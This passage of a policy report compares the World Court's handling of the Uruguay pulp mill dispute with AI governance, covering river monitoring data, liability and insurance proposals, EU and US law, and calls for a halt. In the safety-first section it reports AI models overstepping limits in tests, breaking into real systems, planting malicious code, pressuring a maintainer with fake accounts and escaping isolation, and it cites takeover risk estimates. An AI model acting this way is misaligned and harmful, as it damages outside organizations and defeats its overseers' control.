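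| Total chromium | 1 mg per litre | 220 in August 2017 |
| Solids that settle within two hours | 1 ml per litre | 9 in August 2017 |
| Temperature | 30 °C | 38.5 and 37.4 in 2015 |
| pH of water from a stormwater pond | 6 to 9 | 10.7 in 2011 |
| Fibres | None allowed | Present once, in 2018 |
| Solids caught by a 10 mm screen | None allowed | Present in 2018, 2019 and 2020 |

Most of these look minor except the chromium reading, which was 220 times the limit. That could mean a serious discharge or a mistake in the units, and CARU lists it without comment. The solids sample from the same day was also far over its limit, so something may really have gone wrong at the mill.

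The committee also found ten days on which the mill discharged more of a pollutant than its permitted monthly average, eight of them for phosphorus. These are only rough signs of a breach, because one day's sample had to represent a whole month. The highest phosphorus reading was 0.11 tonnes, in December 2016, against a limit of 0.074. At that rate, the mill would have released about 40 tonnes in a year, only 0.2 per cent of the river's total phosphorus as the judges understood it.

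In 2013 Uruguay decided alone to increase the mill's output, which angered Argentina. The increase could have harmed the river even if the effluent became no dirtier, because the mill would discharge more of it. Seven of the eight days with high phosphorus came after 2013, but so did about three-quarters of the monitoring period, so about six would be expected even if nothing at the mill had changed. This is too little data to show whether the increase did harm.

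At the mouth of the Gualeguaychú, CARU counted 505 readings above the limits in the same period. This count can't be compared directly with the mill's twelve because the limits are quite different. The standard for the Gualeguaychú is meant for drinking-water sources and bathing, and allows only a twentieth as much chromium as Uruguay allows in effluent. Iron was over the limit on all 122 visits, which may be due more to the local soil than to any polluter. The weedkiller atrazine exceeded its limit sixteen times and probably came from farms. These figures still suggest that the river had other sources of pollution that deserved attention, as Uruguay's lawyers had said in 2006.

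*Monitoreo en el río Uruguay en la zona de influencia* (González, Juárez and colleagues, 2024) presents the committee's river monitoring for 2019. One of the four scientists, Eugenio Lorenzo, had been in Uruguay's delegation at the Court as a consultant to DINAMA, so the committee's members are not entirely detached from the dispute. But a joint committee requires scientists from both countries to endorse the same measurements, whereas in 2010 the judges had to rely on separate sets for the working mill. Publication has been slow. The 2019 river report came out in August 2024, and the effluent data for 2021 in July 2025.

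### Whether the record vindicates the 2006 refusal

Nothing in this record resembles the catastrophe that some people feared, but that is weak evidence about whether the decision of July 2006 was right. Suppose one adviser had then put the chance of serious damage before the final judgment at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and both seemed equally credible. The chance of no serious damage was 99 per cent on the first estimate and 80 per cent on the second. Learning that no serious damage occurred should therefore raise confidence in the first adviser only from 50 to about 55 per cent. Yet a 20 per cent chance of irreparable damage might well have justified a halt.

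Forecasts are a better test because they can be wrong even when nothing terrible happens. DINAMA expected the mill to release 20 tonnes of phosphorus a year, and it released about 15 in 2008, which suggests the assessment was reasonably sound on that point. The same assessment used 6 milligrams per litre as the maximum for AOX, and the mill exceeded that within two months, though apparently not for long.

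The committee's data also don't cover the period that mattered most for the 2006 order. The judges had to consider damage before their final judgment, which came in April 2010. The committee took its first samples in 2011 and began sampling the river only in September 2012. The evidence for the mill's first two and a half years is what the two governments, Botnia and the IFC's consultants collected at the time. The data from before the mill opened come from CARU's general monitoring of the river, which according to Uruguay went back almost 15 years, and 15 months of sampling by DINAMA. The committee visited the mill only about once a month, so it could easily have missed a short spill.

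The 2025 figures show how often the mill's effluent broke its limits, but not whether fish stocks have changed or whether the limits are strict enough for that stretch of the river. In 2010 the judges simply reasoned that CARU "must have taken into account" the river's sensitivity near Fray Bentos when it set its standards (paragraph 214), and neither government had argued otherwise.

The later record shows a weakness in the 2006 order, which relied on Argentina's freedom to come back with new facts. Joint results that take three to five years to appear would have come too late to stop damage in progress. The refusal was still reasonable on the evidence of July 2006, and would have been even if the mill had later had a serious accident that nobody could have foreseen.

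### The climate opinion of July 2025

The Court addressed scientific uncertainty again in July 2025, when it gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the United Nations General Assembly. An advisory opinion sets out the law without deciding a dispute between states. The opinion relies repeatedly on the pulp mills judgment, especially for the rule that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

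The opinion goes further than the 2010 judgment on precaution. In 2010 the Court said only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant". It now treats the approach as a guide to what due diligence requires, and agrees with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (paragraph 294). States should not delay prevention because the science is uncertain (paragraph 293). They must also seek the scientific information they need, as far as their resources allow, so a government cannot protect itself by remaining ignorant (paragraph 283).

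How much a state must do depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The Court calls the standard for climate change "stringent", partly because the danger is "indisputably established" (paragraphs 137 and 138). In the pulp mills case the danger itself was in doubt, so the passage about plausible indications is more useful for cases like it than the one about stringency.

That passage sets a low threshold, close to the "reasonable basis of uncertainty" that Vinuesa asked for in 2006. Vinuesa would have suspended construction on that basis, while the 2025 opinion requires a state to take the risk seriously and respond appropriately. Uruguay could have argued that it did this by making the companies revise their assessments and by attaching conditions to their permits. Argentina could have answered that taking a risk seriously includes telling the neighbour about it in time.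 Under the opinion, due diligence may require notification and consultation (paragraph 299).

The Court also took a different view of small contributions. It held that activities that are insignificant alone may together create a risk of significant harm, and that states must assess these cumulative effects (paragraph 276). A court that applied this to the River Uruguay would have to look beyond the finding that Orion supplied 0.08 per cent of the phosphorus and ask what Uruguay and Argentina were doing about the total. Uruguay might still have won, because it could point to the agreement on sewage at Fray Bentos.

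The passages on precaution and due diligence concern how a state must behave when the science is uncertain. They do not change the 2010 ruling on who must prove a disputed fact. The closest thing to a reversal of the burden of proof is a remark about states outside the climate treaties. If such a state does not cooperate with the treaty states in an equivalent way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its obligations under general international law (paragraph 315).

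The remark is about climate policy, not factories on rivers, but it ties the burden of proof to a failure to cooperate rather than to scientific doubt. Under that rule, Uruguay would have had to prove that the mill was harmless because it had authorized the mill without consulting Argentina. The ordinary rule would still have applied to a state that followed the procedure. Al-Khasawneh and Simma came close to this position in 2010 when they argued that a breach of procedure is an essential indicator of whether a state has also failed to protect the river.

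## The case for letting AI developers proceed at their own risk

No published work appears to apply the Court's 2006 or 2007 orders to AI, so the comparison below is this report's own. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, is the closest work. It argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate AI, because AI might cause human extinction. Its footnotes on precaution cite textbooks by Philippe Sands and Alan Boyle, who argued for opposite sides in the pulp mills case.

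An AI developer is in roughly Uruguay's position. It wants to continue an activity that other people fear, and nobody knows for certain how dangerous it is. A government that followed the Court's 2006 approach would let the developer continue unless someone produced evidence of imminent and irreparable harm, and would hold it liable for any harm it caused. But a treaty gave Argentina a right to be consulted, and most people whom an AI system might harm have no such right. They would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the developer's liability for protection.

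### What developers learn by building

The case for this approach is strongest where nobody can learn much about a danger without going ahead. Boyle could tell the judges how the effluent would probably dilute, because engineers could model the river and had run similar mills elsewhere. A new AI model is harder to assess without running it. The UK's AI Security Institute had to give one model an impossible test to discover that it would attack the institute's own test systems, an episode that Porcaro (2026) mentions in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

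Some problems appear only when people use a system for real work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool from the medical records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did far worse in hospitals than in validation. A regulator that demanded proof of safety first might still have approved it based on the validation results.

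Tests can also ease fears. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon start improving itself, and this result is some evidence against that. Kapoor and colleagues expect models to keep improving quickly, so they plan to repeat the exercise with newer ones.

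Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting holds only if the delay brings useful information. A halt to training would cut off the main source of information about the next model, but researchers could still study existing models and build better tools for seeing what happens inside them. Learning by building is therefore a good reason to build in steps and examine each one, but not to build as fast as possible.

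### What a halt would cost

Uruguay gave a figure for what it would lose from a halt. Nobody can confidently do the same for AI, but some of the losses are easy to name. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they criticize people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

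The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, put the point more strongly when California debated a safety bill for the most advanced models in 2024. It said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats", as Druzin and colleagues record. The governor vetoed the bill. The group's argument resembles the Court's reason for refusing Argentina, which had shown gaps in the evidence but little sign of actual danger. The argument is less persuasive for AI, because engineers had long experience with pulp mills, while nobody has experience with AI systems more capable than today's.

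A halt may also favour whoever ignores it. In March 2023 industry leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and no pause followed. Druzin and colleagues think strong Chinese models have since intensified competition. If one country stops its own developers, foreign developers can continue, and they may be less careful. Uruguay made a similar argument when it warned that the companies would take their mills to another country.

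Liability also puts careful countries at some disadvantage by making development more expensive there. But a legislature can impose liability based on where a product is sold rather than where it is developed. Under European law, the importer of a defective product is liable along with its foreign manufacturer, so a developer does not escape liability by training its model abroad, though it could escape a domestic ban on training that way.

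### Why the developer must face a real bill

The Court warned that Uruguay bore "all risks", but Uruguay lost nothing in the end. If AI developers expected the same treatment, a similar warning would not make them more careful. The case for letting them proceed at their own risk depends on their expecting to bear the consequences.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked out in most detail how AI developers might proceed at their own risk. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he starts from the fact that the price an AI company and its customers agree on leaves out the risk to everyone else. If the company has to pay for harm to outsiders, it has a reason to spend money preventing that harm, or to wait. He thinks this works even when the government does not know how to make a system safe, because the company has to find out. Most of the expertise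 is in the companies, though even they don't yet know how to build safe systems.

Rules can also go out of date, whereas a duty to pay for harm applies whatever a model's design. An article in Lawfare gives the example of compulsory audits for models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that a new design made dangerous.

Such a duty ordinarily rests on negligence. The injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which means naming a precaution that would have prevented the injury. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (Weil, 2024) predicts that this will be extremely difficult, partly because American courts do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. A developer that followed the industry's usual practice would often owe nothing. Argentina faced a similar problem in 2010, because Uruguay's duty to prevent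 pollution required only diligence.

Under strict liability, people have to pay for injuries they cause, however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro thinks advanced AI belongs in this category.

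Strict liability fits the idea of proceeding at one's own risk much better than negligence does, because the builder pays for harm even if it was careful. Courts may not apply it, however. Training the most advanced models is uncommon enough to qualify, but the doctrine covers physical harm, and an AI system that steals data or empties bank accounts may cause none.

Neither rule helps if the company has no money. Weil therefore wants legislatures to require insurance before a company trains or releases an advanced system, and to require more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have to agree that the risk was acceptable, which should restrain a company whose managers are too optimistic. Weil told Filan that existing policies stop at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths.

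### Weil's punitive damages

Insurance leaves out the disasters that people fear most, since nobody can collect damages from a bankrupt company or after human extinction. Weil proposes charging companies for those disasters before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can handle, the company would pay compensation for that harm, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

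He gives an example in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company was lucky, because the same fault in a system with broader goals could have done far more damage. Each patient would receive punitive damages of

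S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected cost of the harm that no court could compensate. CP is the patient's compensation and CT is the total for everyone the system injured, so CP ÷ CT is the patient's share. EP measures how much precautions against the patient's injury also reduce the chance of the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of the catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the chance of the catastrophe by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of EP across all the injuries.

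Suppose that releasing the system created a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, and valuing each death at $10 million makes N $1 billion. Suppose the system also did $50 million of ordinary harm, some by deceiving patients and the rest through simple mistakes about doses. EA, weighted by the amount of harm, is then 0.4.

| Injuries | Compensation | EP | Punitive damages |
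|---|---|---|---|
| From deception | $10 million | 1 | $500 million |
| From dosing mistakes | $40 million | 0.25 | $500 million |

The deceived patients get $50 in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation and the other patients get $12.50, because deception is a better sign that a system might do something catastrophic. The company pays $1 billion in all. It could never pay the $10 trillion that a million deaths would cost, but it may be able to pay $1 billion for a 1 in 10,000 chance of those deaths. If the company had expected this bill before release, a precaution that halved the chance would have been worth up to $500 million to it.

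The calculation assumes that the smaller harm was certain to happen. Weil defines CT as expected harm but proposes to estimate it from the harm the system actually did, and the two differ if the chance of that harm was only one in ten. If CT is set at the actual $50 million, the company faces a one in ten chance of paying $1 billion, an expected payment of $100 million for a risk worth ten times as much. If CT is set at the $5 million the company should have expected, the punitive damages rise to $10 billion. The company's expected payment is then correct, but the damages use up the whole of the largest insurance policy.

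If no smaller accident comes first, the company pays nothing for the risk. Weil accepts that his proposal would work badly if these warning accidents are rare, and that companies might prevent the minor accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. The EP figure should discourage this, because it attaches most of the money to injuries with the same cause as the catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would also help, since a company would need cover whether or not it expected any warning accidents.

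American law would have to change before a court could do any of this. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that did not happen. The US Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and the ratio in the example is 20 to 1. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes, and a statute would also warn companies in advance. He is still pursuing the plan, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by him in February on strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

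### European law in December 2026

The European Union will soon go some way in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts can consider its ability to keep learning after release. The developer cannot contract out of this liability.

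The Directive also addresses a problem Argentina had in 2010, when it had to prove its case even though Botnia and Uruguay knew more about the effluent. Under the Directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the company. If the company withholds it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.

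Many losses fall outside the Directive. Only individuals can claim, so a firm that loses its files to someone else's AI agent has no claim under it. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use purely for work, and damage to data they do not use for work at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that money an agent loses is not covered either, and that the bank JPMorgan makes its customers bear such losses. A developer is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may exclude harm during testing.

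For uncertain dangers, the most important exception is a defence for defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available. It places the risk of those defects on the injured person, whereas a developer proceeding at its own risk would bear it. The defence is weaker for a developer that keeps updating its system, because it doesn't cover defects that become discoverable while the developer still controls the product. Member states may also drop the defence, and Finland plans to do so.

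National parliaments have to turn the Directive into law, and most were late. When Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) reviewed their progress around September, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Finland and Sweden had removed the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect. The change would make the test easier for claimants to meet, though the Directive may not allow it.

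The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new rules this October. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants a law that also covers testing and development. The centre-right answered that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, is enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, says some members see a gap because neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when developers' experiments go wrong.

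### American law and the insurers

In the United States, whether a developer has to pay depends mostly on each state's general law of negligence, defective products and dangerous activities. How that law applies to AI that acts on its own is unsettled, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself calls this an open legal question. California has had a safety law for advanced AI since 2025, but it is mainly about publishing safety practices and reporting incidents rather than compensating victims. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

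OpenAI made that request after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said OpenAI's management was responsible, "not a bunch of agents", as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*. His remark has no legal force, but it suggests that making developers answer for their agents has support in a government generally wary of regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

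*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a lawsuit seeking a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The suit is closer to Argentina's request than a claim for damages would be, because it aims to prevent future harm, so the court may have to decide how much evidence of a future attack would justify an order.

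Insurers are cautious as well. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies. A company whose policy has such an exclusion must buy separate cover or pay those claims itself. This is partly good news for Weil's plan, since he wants cautious decision-makers and insurers who refuse to cover a risk by default are being cautious. But if insurers would not sell the cover at any price, compulsory insurance would in effect ban development, even though the government had chosen to let developers proceed.

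### Proving the cause and pricing the harm

Liability deters nobody if victims cannot prove who harmed them. Weil thinks many AI harms will be easier to trace than pollution, because a particular company trained and released the system. The break-in at Hugging Face gives some reason for doubt, since OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agent was responsible, according to Porcaro, citing Reuters. Still, the company did find out, and its records could show what caused the harm, which no record could do for the algae on the River Uruguay. Rules requiring developers to keep such records and hand them over would make responsibility much easier to prove.

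The Directive's presumptions would help with what remains, within limits. Argentina would still have had to show that Orion was a likely cause of the February 2009 bloom, which would have been hard because the mill supplied so little of the river's phosphorus. A victim of AI with such weak evidence would probably lose too. Liability also works poorly when thousands of systems each contribute a little to the same harm, and Weil himself prefers a tax for ordinary pollution of that kind.

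Often several companies contribute to the harm. One trains a model, another adapts it for a particular task, and a third sells it. In most American states the victim can collect the full amount from any liable company, which can then recover a share from the others. The Directive allows much the same. The victim therefore does not have to work out who did what, but a small firm may not be able to pay for a large developer's mistake while it waits to recover the money.

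Some agents may have no identifiable owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, regards this as a gap in corporate liability. The gap is real, but halting identifiable developers would not close it either.

Courts are used to pricing actual injuries, but not catastrophes that did not happen. Weil proposes that experts use tests of the model to estimate the chance that it could cause a given disaster, and the chance that it would do so if it could. If each is 1 per cent, multiplying them gives the 1 in 10,000 chance in the clinical trial example. Adding up the risks of all the disasters that the experts have examined gives a minimum for the total risk. The jury would have to judge by what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

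Experts disagree so much about AI that this method could produce almost any figure. If a second expert persuaded the jury that the chance was 1 in a million, N would fall from $1 billion to $10 million. Weil replies that juries need not be accurate, as long as they do not err consistently in one direction, because companies respond to the average damages they expect to pay. Errors would average out for a company with hundreds of cases, but a developer might face just one, and an insurer would charge heavily for the uncertainty.

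But this difficulty is no reason to prefer a halt, because an official deciding whether to stop a model has to make the same estimate, as does a judge applying the Leubsdorf-Posner rule. With liability, the estimate at least comes after an accident has provided some evidence about how the system fails.

Victims also have to want to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Such a bargain can deter a developer as well as a judgment can, and Denmark's payment to Finland shows that a builder will pay to remove a legal risk. But the victim needs bargaining power, and an individual who suffers a small loss has very little.

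For reasons like these, some lawyers want liability only as a stopgap until regulators have written proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with three of them, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. He does not object to safety rules as long as the legislation says expressly that a company can follow them and still be liable. That condition is sensible, because a developer that could avoid paying for harm by following the rules would no longer be proceeding at its own risk.

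### Making more of the damage repairable

Kapoor and colleagues call AI a transformative technology but expect the speed of human and organizational change to determine how quickly it has effects. They want serious institutional reform and a wide range of defences centred on resilience, the ability of a society to absorb damage and recover. They consider resilience the most neglected defence today. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

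None of this commits them to letting developers proceed at their own risk, since it is compatible with requiring permits for the most dangerous systems. But resilience would make the own-risk approach safer. In 2006 the Court asked whether harm to the river would be irreparable, and whether harm can be repaired depends partly on how well people have prepared. An attack that erases a hospital's records does permanent damage if there is no copy. If there is a good copy, the hospital loses some money and has a difficult week, and the developer can pay for nearly all of the harm.

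Resilience also helps when there is nobody to sue, whether the attacker is an ownerless agent or a developer in a country that ignores foreign judgments. The main difficulty is cost, because the hospital would normally pay for its own backups even though the developer created part of the need for them. A government could charge developers in advance for some of that work. They would then bear a part of the risk that neither the Court's 2006 order nor an ordinary lawsuit would have placed on them.

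## The case for making AI developers show safety first

In 2006 the Court could let Uruguay build because a half-built mill caused no pollution, the Court could still order a finished mill demolished, and Uruguay, as a state, had the money to pay compensation. People who want AI developers to show safety first argue that almost none of these conditions hold for advanced AI.

### Harm before release

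AI developers have to run a model to test it, so they have no equivalent of the months when the Orion mill was still being built. In 2026, several models acted against outsiders during testing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's family of AI models, got into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. One model copied a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put harmful code into a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no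 sign that the models worked together, hid their actions or had any goal beyond the exercise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had similar trouble that July. The institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they could do before their public release, as its *Incident Report* explains. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. In a statement quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*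 (2026), the institute still saw "a shift in the risk landscape" because harm could now arise in research as well as through deliberate misuse.

These incidents weaken but do not destroy the distinction between building and running. Anthropic believes its four would not have happened if the testers had cut off internet access as they intended. A sealed test is a little like a mill with its outlet closed, so better isolation would restore much of the safety that Uruguay's lawyers claimed for construction. But isolation can fail, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment that same month.

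Outsiders also find it harder to notice when something goes wrong with AI than with a pulp mill. Argentines could watch the Orion mill being built from their own side of the river. Even Anthropic didn't find its fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. While the developer holds the only copies, withdrawing a model is much easier than demolishing a factory. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026. The company restored them on 1 July. An order to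 stop is therefore a more believable threat for a model that people can reach only through its developer than demolition was for the Orion mill.

Once someone else has a model's weights, no court can get every copy back. Some developers publish their weights, and the safeguards they build in may not last. In October UK AISI examined open-weight AI models of proteins whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but the institute thought users might undo it by training the models further.

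Thieves could steal other developers' model weights. Paul Christiano, who invented a standard way of training AI from human feedback, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If a rival steals a model or the methods behind it, a later order for the original developer to stop will not bind the rival.

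### Harms larger than the company

Uruguay could probably have paid for the worst damage that anyone seriously predicted. By its own figures, its economy produced about $17.5 billion a year. Losing the whole fishery, worth roughly $0.9 billion, would have cost it about 5 per cent of one year's output.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone who can lose at most what they own will treat any larger harm as if it were only that large, so they will take too little care and take up dangerous activities too readily. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since much of it would cover harm they would never have to pay for.

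Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the chance would save other people $5 billion on average but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not take it.

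Compulsory insurance and punitive damages reduce this gap without closing it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell had already argued that liability works better where the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, and that rules made in advance work better where those people could not pay for the harm or would probably never be sued. Developers know more about their models than officials do and could not pay for a catastrophe, so Shavell's argument supports using both.

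### People who never agreed to the risk

By signing the 1975 Statute, Argentina accepted that Uruguay could build on the river under certain conditions, and it had a court to go to if Uruguay ignored them. The fishermen of Gualeguaychú had not signed it themselves, but their government had. The owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's code had no agreement with anyone about the test, and neither did the software maintainer Mythos 5 tried to pressure.

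Lack of consent alone cannot justify a ban. Governments license cars without asking every pedestrian, and a rule of unanimous consent would have stopped the mills, the Great Belt bridge and most other projects. Lack of consent is a more serious objection when compensation is impossible. People harmed by a neighbour's risky project can usually expect payment, which partly makes up for never having been asked. Victims would get nothing after a catastrophe that killed them or bankrupted the developer.

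A legislature can consent on people's behalf, much as Argentina's government did. That would be a reason to let elected officials, rather than a company, decide how much risk is acceptable, though voters in one country still could not consent for people in other countries.

### Courts, treaties and the speed of AI

Argentina waited almost four years for its judgment, and AI models can improve a great deal in less time than that. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the longest task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up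 to 27 hours.

At that rate, task length would double thirteen times during a case as long as Argentina's, and models would be completing tasks that take a person a century. This is not a forecast, only an illustration of how long four years is in this field. The Court took ten weeks just to rule on Argentina's request for a halt. Even in that time, task length would grow by more than half, so the judges would be deciding about a model that its developer had already improved on.

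Speed matters because the 2006 order relied on Argentina's freedom to return to court with new facts, and Argentina had thirteen months to do so before Orion was expected to open. Speed is less of a problem in a national court, which can issue an emergency order within days, but the judge would still need evidence that somebody had already gathered.

A country that feared an American or Chinese AI model could not easily take the dispute to the World Court. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, as Argentina and Uruguay had done in their 1975 Statute. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. The country would therefore need a treaty that covered the dispute, and no treaty on AI resembles the 1975 Statute.

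AI has no equivalent of CARU either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline is useful after an accident, whereas CARU was entitled to see a plan before construction began. Uruguay bypassed CARU twice, so a commission doesn't guarantee compliance, but CARU's minutes at least gave Argentina good evidence of the breach.

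### Calls for a conditional halt

The best-known demand for safety first is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. The requirement for scientific consensus is a strong form of the precautionary principle, and the requirement for public support addresses the complaint that nobody asked the people at risk.

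The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, turned a similar demand into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power for training any model, track the specialized chips used for training, and prohibit research towards superintelligence. Existing AI systems would stay in use. The institute concedes in the draft that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

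In public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, meaning that no person or government could stop them. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he thinks it stays exceptionally high even if governments intervene. When he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

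Christiano asks for a narrower halt than the one in the *Statement*. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. As Patel (2026) summarizes his reasoning in *Paul Christiano*, China could otherwise steal an advanced system during a period of very rapid progress, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Fixing the security would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

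The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants AI developers to stop completely. He compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down does not help much if the driver can't see the edge. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he applies this comparison to Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. He thinks the wait amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

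### How likely a catastrophe is

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities behind these demands. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, but Constantin reports that he admits few people share his view on pausing. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, takes a position somewhere between them in *Updates from METR report* (2026). METR's recent findings convinced him that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He still thinks it "far from inevitable" that this would lead to runaway progress, because experiments need computing power, which extra AI researchers cannot supply by themselves.

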